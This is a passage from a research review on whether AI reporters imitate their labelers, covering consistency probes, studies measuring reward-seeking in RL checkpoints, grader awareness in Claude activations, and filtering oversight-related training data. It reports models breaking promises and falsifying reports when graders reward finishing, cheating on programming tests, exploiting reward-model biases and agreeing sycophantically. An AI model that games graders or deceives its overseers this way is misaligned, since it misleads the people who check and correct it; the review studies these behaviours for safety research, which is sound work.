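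$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second requires a confident answer, so the probe can't give 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this test doesn't single out truth. A probe can make both terms zero by tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether Alice would answer yes. It outputs 1 and 0 for questions in one group, and 0 and 1 for questions in the other. A person's beliefs are usually about as consistent as the facts, so a labeler's verdict passes the test as easily as the truth does. Which one the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

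Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes often detected an opinion planted in the prompt more readily than the correct answer. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and stated a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have detected a representation of Alice, because a feature that registers whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice would give the same result.

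In another experiment, the researchers did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The researchers then gave the model a new text about a company, without Alice's answer. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted that she would get the topic wrong, and these differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

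This is closer to a human simulator, because the model had to work out what Alice would say. But the examples also made her wrong answer a natural continuation of the text, so the probes may have found what the model was going to write. With correct labels, ordinary supervised probes did well in all of these experiments. The labels could separate the truth from Alice's opinion because the two often differed in training, which isn't the case when labelers can check every training episode.

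Later work confirmed the problem and extended it to more methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to math problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Superficial changes to the text had less effect. For most methods, extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2.

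Canavan and colleagues also used a set of fact-checked political statements. Even when the prompt was about whether a statement was correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. So did a probe trained on correct labels for simple number comparisons, in the hope that it would carry over to harder questions. Part of the reason may be that a model of this size lacks the information needed to judge many of the statements. They did not test students fine-tuned on weak labels, so their results don't contradict Burns and colleagues' more hopeful ones.

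### Labels from real people

The experiments above use small models, simple rules and fictional characters as labelers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from real people with labels a model produced for itself. Its method searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable, meaning the model can guess each label from the others. The method also applies simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

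One task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, and language models are much better at this than people. Five human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and on 53.8% of the 48 pairs whose labels the researchers used as examples in a prompt. The model's accuracy was 79.7% with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones. Its accuracy was lower with the annotators' labels, so poor human labels did reduce its performance.

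This doesn't show that the model imitated the annotators, because Wen and colleagues compared its answers with the truth, not with the annotators' particular mistakes. The model also had little to imitate, since labels barely better than a coin toss contain almost no information about the task, and 48 yes-or-no labels can favor an imitator by at most 48 bits.

A larger comparison used 2,048 pairs of chatbot responses from the Alpaca dataset, each labeled by one person. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the majority of four people. The model was 65.5% accurate after training on the human labels and 68.0% accurate after training on its own labels. Its own labels may have been better because they had fewer of one person's quirks and so were closer to what a typical person would say. That would make the model a better simulator of people in general without making it a better translator.

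The result on TruthfulQA is more informative, because that test consists of questions about which many people hold false beliefs. Without any human labels, the larger Llama model was 90.9% accurate, close to the 92.0% it reached with correct labels. CCS reached only 63%. The labeling that was most coherent by the model's measure therefore followed the facts rather than the popular misconceptions. The model may have seen the test questions during its original training, which Wen and colleagues couldn't check directly. Even if it hadn't, published corrections of common errors would have helped it.

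Wen and colleagues hoped that mutual predictability would avoid the problem that Farquhar and colleagues had found, but later results give reason to doubt this. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation and produces labels about as accurate as those from mutual predictability. It sorted political statements by their leaning when the prompt asked about correctness. A model's own labels can replace a labeler's mistakes with whatever view is most prominent in the model, which may be somebody else's opinion.

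A direct test of imitation saliency would need many more labels from people who make predictable mistakes, and would count how many of those mistakes the reporter repeats. Burns and colleagues suggested using third-grade children to supervise a strong model. If the children were right 60% of the time and the model could predict all their answers, 1,000 labels would favor imitation by about 970 bits, roughly the length Christiano assumed for a pointer to the labelers' answers.

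## Training-run studies: what models represent about their graders

A language model has usually gone through reinforcement learning (RL) before anyone attaches a reporter to it. In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of tests that check whether a program works, another language model with a list of criteria, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human ratings. Predicting what the grader will reward helps on almost any task, so RL might teach the model to represent its overseer even where training on text didn't. This would be the system's own overseer, whereas most probing studies cover representations of fictional characters or users.

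In 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI and Anthropic found evidence that some frontier models represent the process that scores them, and that these representations affect what the models do.

### Reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. People often confuse this with reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking but has no concept of a grader. A model that decides against cheating on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, although it behaves as intended.

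As with reporters, the difficulty is that a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. When the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeker produces what looks correct to the grader instead of what is correct.

Reading a model's written reasoning, which sometimes mentions graders, can miss reward-seeking because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. The reasoning also often doesn't lead clearly to the final action. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behavior changed.

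### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a belief would be to put new information in the prompt. But the beliefs in this study are false and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of code, so a model might not accept them. Models also sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they expect the evaluators to prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. Their contrastive version works as follows:

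1. The researchers choose two ways of doing something that work equally well. For example, a Python program can build a list with a for-loop or with a comprehension, which does the same job in one line.
2. They describe a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another in which a different authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. Two more descriptions reverse these preferences.
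3. A language model expands each description into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles.
4. One copy of the model under study trains on the first two sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total. A second copy trains on the reversed sets.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents cover only what the authorities prefer. If they also showed AI models following those preferences, a copy could simply imitate those models.

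The method needs two authorities with opposite preferences, so that a model can't please both, because changing the model's beliefs about only one can give misleading results. Suppose the documents mention only the grader's preference for comprehensions, and the model starts using more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer, and it ruined their first version of the test. They trained several models to please a known authority, then gave each one documents about a single authority. Behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents covered. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favored comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions.

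The measure of which authority wins is a difference in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the rate of comprehensions in the work of the copy that learned that the grader prefers them, and $p_2$ is the rate in the work of the copy that learned that the grader prefers loops. A positive gap means that the model's work shifts toward what it learned the grader prefers. Log-odds account for how little room a rate near 0% or 100% has to move. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

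To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users was the least effective of the three. Changes between versions of a model are therefore better evidence than the sign of a single gap. Comparing versions also cancels out accidental differences between the documents, such as one authority seeming more believable, because every version trains on the same documents.

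### Grader beliefs and broken promises

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

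The gap in the grader's favor grew on average between the early and late checkpoints across 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps for pairs without the grader, such as users against European law, stayed flat or changed much less. If later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets the researchers looked at closely.

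The promise task also tested honesty, which is more important than coding style. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model must then either break the promise or fail to complete its programming task. For this test, the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise, and the last column applies the formula above to the two rates.

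| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher for the late checkpoint and about twice as high for the early one. The checkpoints differed similarly on a task in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

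The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before training on any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise most of the time, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they brought honesty to mind in general.

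To act on such a belief, a model has to connect the grader in the documents with its current task, which no document mentions. At least in the late checkpoint, something in the network links the kind of task that a grader scores with what the grader rewards, which qualifies as a simple overseer model. The written reasoning shows less clearly how this model developed. Earlier work had found that reasoning about graders increased over the same run, but on tests designed to elicit it, the early and late checkpoints both wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts.

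### Reward hackers and an open model

As an independent test, Højmark and colleagues used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. RL on programming tasks had taught both to cheat on the tests that scored them. Using the same documents as before, the researchers measured how far each model's use of comprehensions shifted in the grader's favor, averaged over the three other authorities. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned these models' methods of cheating, so the training seems to have given them a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

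The effect may be smaller in Kimi K2.5 because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which Kimi has less reason to treat as its own. But Redwood's researchers had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and wrote about it more openly, before anyone compared that impression with these measurements.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 but failed to reproduce the main result. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the setup was poor. Olmo's RL may also have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. Still, the evidence for growth during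 training comes from a single run of a single model, so it only weakly supports Meinke's view that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

Researchers also disagree about what the late o3 checkpoint is pursuing. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* objects to the common reading that it was just trying to maximize its reward on the current task, and argues that nobody can yet tell. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do well in training and are hard to tell apart. The dispute matters a great deal for predicting how such a model would act without supervision, but less for reporters, because all of these motivations would give a model some reason to predict its grader.

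### Learning a grader's mistakes

The grader in the o3 experiments has preferences but doesn't make factual mistakes. An earlier study by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) comes closer to the case of the fooled labeler. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, then had four teams investigate it without knowing what it had learned. These biases are features that raise the reward model's score without making the answer better. Højmark and colleagues note that the training used synthetic documents about what reward models prefer, and that the model's behavior then changed to match those preferences.

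So a language model can learn about its overseer's errors by reading about them and then use that knowledge in its answers. A human simulator may therefore learn which mistakes to copy from sources other than the labels in a reporter's training set. Dietz and colleagues used a similar model in their experiment with a trained reporter, and the reporter usually identified the answers that exploited a grader's invented preferences. This shows that the underlying model's knowledge of a grader's biases doesn't necessarily corrupt a reporter trained on good labels.

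### Signs of graders in Claude's activations

Højmark and colleagues inferred what o3 represents from its behavior. Anthropic has looked directly for representations of graders in the activations of its Claude models during RL.

The first results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's safety and abilities. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the model's activations at 50 random points in its output in each episode. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes in words what activations represent, produced a short description for each point. A Claude model then judged whether any of the descriptions concerned a grader or a marking scheme. In around 5% of the episodes, at least one did, although the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it.

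A second classifier looked for "exploitative" awareness, in which the model adapts its behavior to the grader instead of to the task. It flagged 0.5% of all episodes, including some in which the prompt mentioned grading. Anthropic treats both figures as preliminary and doesn't yet trust the procedure to give precise rates. The first figure could be too low, because 50 points cover only a small part of a transcript. NLAs can also describe things that aren't there. Both figures are averages over training, so the final model may differ.

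Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, compares programming environments in which the grader is itself a language model. The environments differ in how easily a model could exploit that grader. Awareness of graders was much more common in the environments where exploitation was easier, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Most awareness of graders was passive, meaning that the model represented that a grader existed but showed no sign of acting on it. Anthropic ran these analyses on another version of the model, which differs from the final one in ways that could change the results.

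To check the NLA's descriptions, Anthropic built simple probes from pairs of sentences. It recorded the activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions that mention training and grading, then used each difference as a direction for grader awareness. Activations from the high-risk environments lay further along these directions than activations from the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, activations from transcripts the NLA had flagged lay further along them than activations from the other transcripts. This agreement supports the NLA's descriptions but is not conclusive, because the two kinds of environment presumably also differ in their text, and Garg's work on floors showed how often differences in text alone can explain a probe's success.

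Anthropic also measured awareness in snapshots from different stages of training. Awareness increased in the high-risk environments according to the NLA, and a separate monitor found more references to nonexistent instructions in the model's written reasoning. Passive awareness grew more than exploitative awareness.

The steering experiments are better evidence that the model uses these representations. Anthropic steered the activations away from grader awareness while the model worked in high-risk environments. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its behavior scores also fell, most of all when the steering direction came from a sentence about exploiting a language-model judge. The content of its solutions mostly stayed the same. The representations therefore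 seem to help the model present its work in the way these graders like.

Transcripts of real use inside the company showed little grader awareness. Making training prompts look more like real use reduced the three habits and the model's reward. But it reduced awareness only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also encourage the habits. Anthropic concludes that these results are no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that grader awareness could affect how training carries over to real use and needs monitoring.

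### Why such traits spread in training

RL can strengthen a behavior only if the model sometimes produces it. How fast the behavior then spreads depends on how common it is and how well it scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula for this from population genetics. If a behavior appears in a share $\pi$ of attempts, and those attempts beat the average for the same task by $\bar{A}$ on a standardized scale, each batch of training raises its log-weight by

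$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose the behavior scores $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives. The average attempt includes the behavior itself, so its advantage over the average is $(1-\pi)g$, and its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)g$. A behavior that appears in 1% of attempts therefore gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. Using both prevalence and advantage, the Beam team predicted how behaviors would change during RL more accurately than it could from prevalence alone.

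The same kind of selection acts on features inside a network. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track the average level $\bar{z}$ of a trait in a population:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

For a language model, the population is its possible outputs, $z$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, and $w$ is how much training multiplies that output's probability. The first term covers selection, and the second covers changes in the outputs' trait scores. In one experiment, researchers trained a model for 20 steps on school mathematics problems and held the trait scores fixed, which left only selection. Of the three internal features they tracked, one initially correlated with correct answers, one with wrong answers, and one with neither.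 The initial correlation indicated the direction in which a feature changed, but not how far or how steadily it changed.

The selection term depends only on correlation with reward, so a feature can become more active without causing any of the reward. Growth in grader awareness during training is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it, since awareness might just accompany careful work. The steering results for Claude are harder to explain this way, because suppressing the representation lowered the reward.

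Most arguments about which traits RL favors have been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test such arguments. One such argument is that varied training favors reward-seeking because it works in many more environments than a narrow habit does. The essay *Physics of RL* supports this with a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

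A rough calculation with the Beam formula shows why. While a behavior is rare, the number of batches it needs to take off is proportional to $1/(\pi g)$. Suppose training divides its batches equally among $N$ kinds of environment. A habit that helps in only one kind gains ground in one batch out of $N$, whereas reward-seeking gains ground in all of them. Reward-seeking therefore takes off first if

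$$N > \frac{\pi_h\, g_h}{\pi_r\, g_r},$$

with $h$ for the habit and $r$ for reward-seeking. If both score equally well, and the habit starts out in 1% of attempts and reward-seeking in 0.01%, it takes more than 100 kinds of environment. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it takes more than 1,000. On a plot with logarithmic axes this boundary is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* found a nearly straight one in its own model.

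The order matters because reward-seeking has no advantage once a habit already earns full reward. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking helps equally in every environment and that habits never transfer between environments, and neither assumption will be quite true. Even so, a useful experiment would be to vary the number of environments at fixed compute and run the contrastive test on each resulting model. A difference in the number of environments might also explain why o3 and Olmo gave different results.

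### From graders to labelers

All of these models are policies. They choose actions, and RL reinforces the actions that score well. A reporter, by contrast, usually learns from labels that give the answer directly.

The argument about variety applies to reporters in a modified form. A pointer to the labelers' answers works for every question, just as pleasing the grader works in every environment, so a wider range of questions could favor imitation unless the world model already represents events in human terms. But a reporter doesn't have to imitate by chance before training can reinforce imitation. How easily the reporter can read a feature matters more than how often the underlying model acts on it.

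A model could therefore represent its grader accurately without using that representation to choose actions. A reporter could still use the representation as a ready-made model of the overseer, so low scores for reward-seeking wouldn't rule out a human simulator.

The content of the representation is a bigger obstacle to carrying these results over. The findings on Claude suggest that RL can lead a model to represent how its own outputs are judged, which is the kind of knowledge that makes a pointer short. But Anthropic mostly found awareness that some grader exists, not knowledge of how it would judge a given answer. Most graders in these studies are also automated, and knowing what a set of software tests will accept doesn't help predict whether a person would notice a false camera feed. A reward model trained on people's ratings would be a closer match, especially if the same people went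 on to label the reporter's data.

The documents in the o3 experiments also stated what the grader rewards, so the model only had to remember and apply that preference. A human simulator has to work out a verdict that nobody has stated, and language models predict human raters' verdicts only moderately well.

The contrastive method may carry over better than the results do. Researchers could train one copy of a world model on documents in which labelers always overlook a certain kind of camera tampering, and another on documents in which they always notice it. They would then train a reporter on each copy, using the same correct labels from episodes without that tampering, and ask both reporters about an episode with it. The reporters' answers should differ if they are human simulators but not if they are direct translators. Belief transfer would be a problem here too, because a model that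 learns that labelers consider the diamond safe may conclude that it is safe, so both sets of documents would have to make clear that this kind of tampering hides a real theft.

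## Intervention studies: withholding or describing the overseer

Developers who worry that a reporter will imitate its labelers can try to keep knowledge of people out of the world model. Or they can leave that knowledge in, tell the model who is judging each answer, and later ask for an answer that would satisfy a better judge. Researchers have tried both approaches, but not yet with a reporter whose labelers were fooled.

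### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that AI safety researchers should put more work into systems that don't model people, mainly because such systems are easier to audit. Suppose people audit an AI's design for a city's transit system. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the auditors probably is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, the design may look good only because the AI made it convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence of understanding.

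A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and the auditors approve all of those and 5% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95.$$

If knowledge of the auditors helps the AI to get 60% of its bad designs approved, the chance falls to about 0.63.

Leaving people out of a system's world model doesn't make the audit fully independent, because developers who reject a bad design, adjust the system and try again are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than that of training, because it acts much less often.

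They also worry that a system pursuing the wrong goal because of a programming error could do more harm if it knows what people care about, and that a good model of human psychology would help it manipulate the people trying to correct it.

In the SmartVault, keeping models of people out of the predictor wouldn't be enough. The separate model that predicts people's ratings is also a human model of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid, and the search for highly rated plans could find one whose video fools people even if the predictor contained no model of them.

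Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it's hard to specify a useful task without modeling what people want, and that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. They think developers should decide early whether to model people, and then either do it very well or not at all.

In the conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant gave a different main reason. Overseers might learn to distinguish a system's reasoning about physics from its reasoning about people, and could then forbid all reasoning about people. Distinguishing manipulation from legitimate reasoning about people would be much harder. Such a ban would also suit detectors like the one in McCarter's mind-blindness proposal, since any trace of a person would be suspicious.

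Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this would rule out human oversight of how the system reasons. A system trained to satisfy people who judge its reasoning will probably learn about those people. Feedback on results alone needn't have this effect, since checking the solution to an equation reveals little about the person who checks it. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system, but by only about 1% in a sales or marketing system. Without such feedback, though, a system may reason in ways that nobody understands. Shah thought that a plan with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one without it. He also thought that a capable enough physics system with goals of its own could start learning about people anyway.

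Shah's objection applies to reporters too, because a reporter's labels contain information about the labelers. Freezing the world model, as in the robot-grasping probe, at least keeps this information out of the world model, so the reporter can learn about people only from its own labels.

### Filtering text about training and oversight

A language model needs human text, but developers can remove the parts that describe how they train and test AI systems. The forum post *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposed excluding documents about how the model itself works and about methods for detecting misaligned AI. The crudest version of this filter would remove whole websites and most machine-learning papers.

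*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) makes the narrower proposal of filtering out details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms. One reason is that recent models use such knowledge. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces behavior. Cam says that the case for filtering still rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments, and that experiments are under way.

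O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research have shown that this kind of filter can be selective. They pretrained language models from scratch with and without information that would help a model subvert its developers' controls, including descriptions of those controls. The filtered models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

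Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed nearly all discussion of AI from the pretraining data. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the documents, which they replaced with repeats of others. They then tested 6.9-billion-parameter models on scenarios in which an AI assistant has to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. Filtering reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. Keeping the original text and adding about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rates to 9% and 6%. O'Brien, who also worked on this project, calls the effect of filtering modest and says the team therefore didn't make it a central recommendation.

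Keeping a model ignorant of misaligned AI can also make later training harder. Tice and colleagues trained another model with added documents about misaligned AI. After further training to make the models safe and helpful, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to train away.

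None of these experiments measured whether the model could still predict its overseers' judgments, and it probably could. Text about AI training describes graders and labeling instructions, but a model can learn what an ordinary person would conclude from a video from novels, news reports, court records and almost everything else people write. Filtering out text about AI training makes it harder to find the model's own labelers but leaves the general model of people intact. In the worked example from the theory section, that would lengthen the pointer $P$ without much reducing $r$, the share of a human model that the world model already supplies. If the pointer grew from 1,000 bits to 4,000, a simulator would still be shorter than a 10,000-bit translator.

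### What filtered models relearn

Filtering makes a reporter less likely to imitate its labelers only if later training doesn't restore the missing knowledge. Experiments on other topics differ widely on how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, about 8% of pretraining documents, without harming the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens about it. They could still use the missing facts when given them in a prompt, so a model trained without text about its overseer could presumably also use a description of the overseer in its prompt. O'Brien worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the study presented filtering too favorably.

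Models regain broader knowledge much faster. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but fine-tuning on less than 0.2% of the number of tokens used in pretraining reversed the effect. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Training that also suppressed medical knowledge raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, still only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

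These studies used different measures, but the subject matter probably also explains part of the difference in their results. A model can infer much of what medical writing is like from the rest of its training data, but it has to learn an isolated fact about a virus separately.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much a model can infer about what was left out of its training data. In one experiment, they trained chess networks only on games in which nobody gives check, then showed them positions with the king in check. Among the legal replies, these networks ranked the player's actual move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for networks trained on all games, so they had mostly learned which replies were good without seeing an example.

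A related network was given games that included checks but was not trained on the replies. It gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, the network stopped making many of these mistakes after less than 1% of the training it would have needed from scratch, while its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same. The network already had most of the skill and mainly had to learn when to apply it.

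For this skill, a simple formula gives the effect of an imperfect filter. Let $f$ be the share of the relevant training that the filter misses, and let $\tau$ be how much the rest of the data contributes, relative to that training. The odds that the network chooses a legal reply, compared with those of an unfiltered network that is equally good at everything else, are

$$\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{filtered}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{unfiltered}}} = \frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

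Early in training, $\tau$ was about 0.15, so a perfect filter cut the odds to 13% of their unfiltered value. Later, $\tau$ was about 0.015, and a perfect filter cut the odds to 1.5%, but one that missed a tenth of the relevant training would have cut them only to 11%. So a filter has a larger effect on better models, but it also has to be more thorough. Better models also relearn faster. In chess and web text, the amount of training needed to relearn fell about tenfold for each unit by which an equally advanced unfiltered model's log-odds exceeded the target.

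Arbitrary rules were harder for the networks to learn. Marosi and Antal scrambled the correct replies to check into a rule that was as hard to learn from scratch as the real one, but the networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training to learn the scrambled rule. If the same holds for overseers, filtering would work best on arbitrary details, such as the five-grain rule in the rice-pouring task, and worst on general facts, such as that people believe what a camera shows them.

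A reporter's own training might restore the missing knowledge, depending on the labels. A few hundred yes-or-no answers carry far less information than 100,000 tokens of text. Reinforcement learning with millions of graded attempts is more likely to restore it, and Anthropic's results on Claude suggest that awareness of graders can grow during such training.

### Systems that could do without human data

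Human models are easiest to keep out of systems whose subject has little to do with people. Leela learned chess by playing itself, and Garrabrant suggested that similar methods might work for mathematics and some physics. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention training in computer-generated environments. The robot-grasping world model learned only from recordings of a robot, although people chose the tasks and built the objects.

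Protein models are a practical example because they train mostly on biological data, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A reporter attached to one would have no existing model of a human labeler to use and would have to build one from scratch. But filtering can be undone here too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored their performance and cost about $80 in computing time.

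Driving models have to predict people, though they may need to represent only how people move. Assistants and video generators have to represent much more about people. Robot models might need little or much of this information, but developers increasingly build them on vision-language models because these can already interpret instructions and recognize objects. Vision-language models are trained on human text, and leaving it out would probably make the robot models perform much worse.

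### Telling the model who is judging

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take the opposite approach by adding a label to each training prompt that describes who will evaluate the answer, including that evaluator's flaws. After training, they replace the label with a description of an ideal evaluator. They hope the model will attribute the flaws in its feedback to the evaluators described in the labels, and drop those flaws when the label changes. Apollo's experiments on o3 also changed what the model believed about its grader, but they used synthetic documents and aimed to measure the model's motives.

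In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on political writing from four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. Each training prompt named the perspective. The test prompts instead named an unbiased perspective, which the model had never seen in this training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated 1,350 pairs of opposing requests even-handedly.

In the other, Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward simulated an evaluator who likes agreement. If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for rejecting it and $s$ for accepting it, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. The label expressed $s$ as a "suggestibility level", which ranged from 33% to 100% during training and was 0% at test time.

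| Measure | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment of political requests | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong agreement with the user | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on addition | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Shuffled labels didn't help, so the improvement came from the match between labels and feedback. On political writing, the original model scored 82.0% when given the same request to be unbiased. The biased training lowered that score, and correct labels recovered a little under half of the loss. A developer with a choice would have done better not to train on this data, although the original model refused more often. Harris and colleagues caution that Haiku may favor writing by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a related model that produced the training data.

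The figures for wrong agreement appear to be shares of all questions, and the user was wrong on only about half of them, so the model without labels accepted nearly every wrong answer. With correct labels, the model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in three. If wrong agreement stayed near the original 47% in those three runs, it averaged about 9% in the other six.

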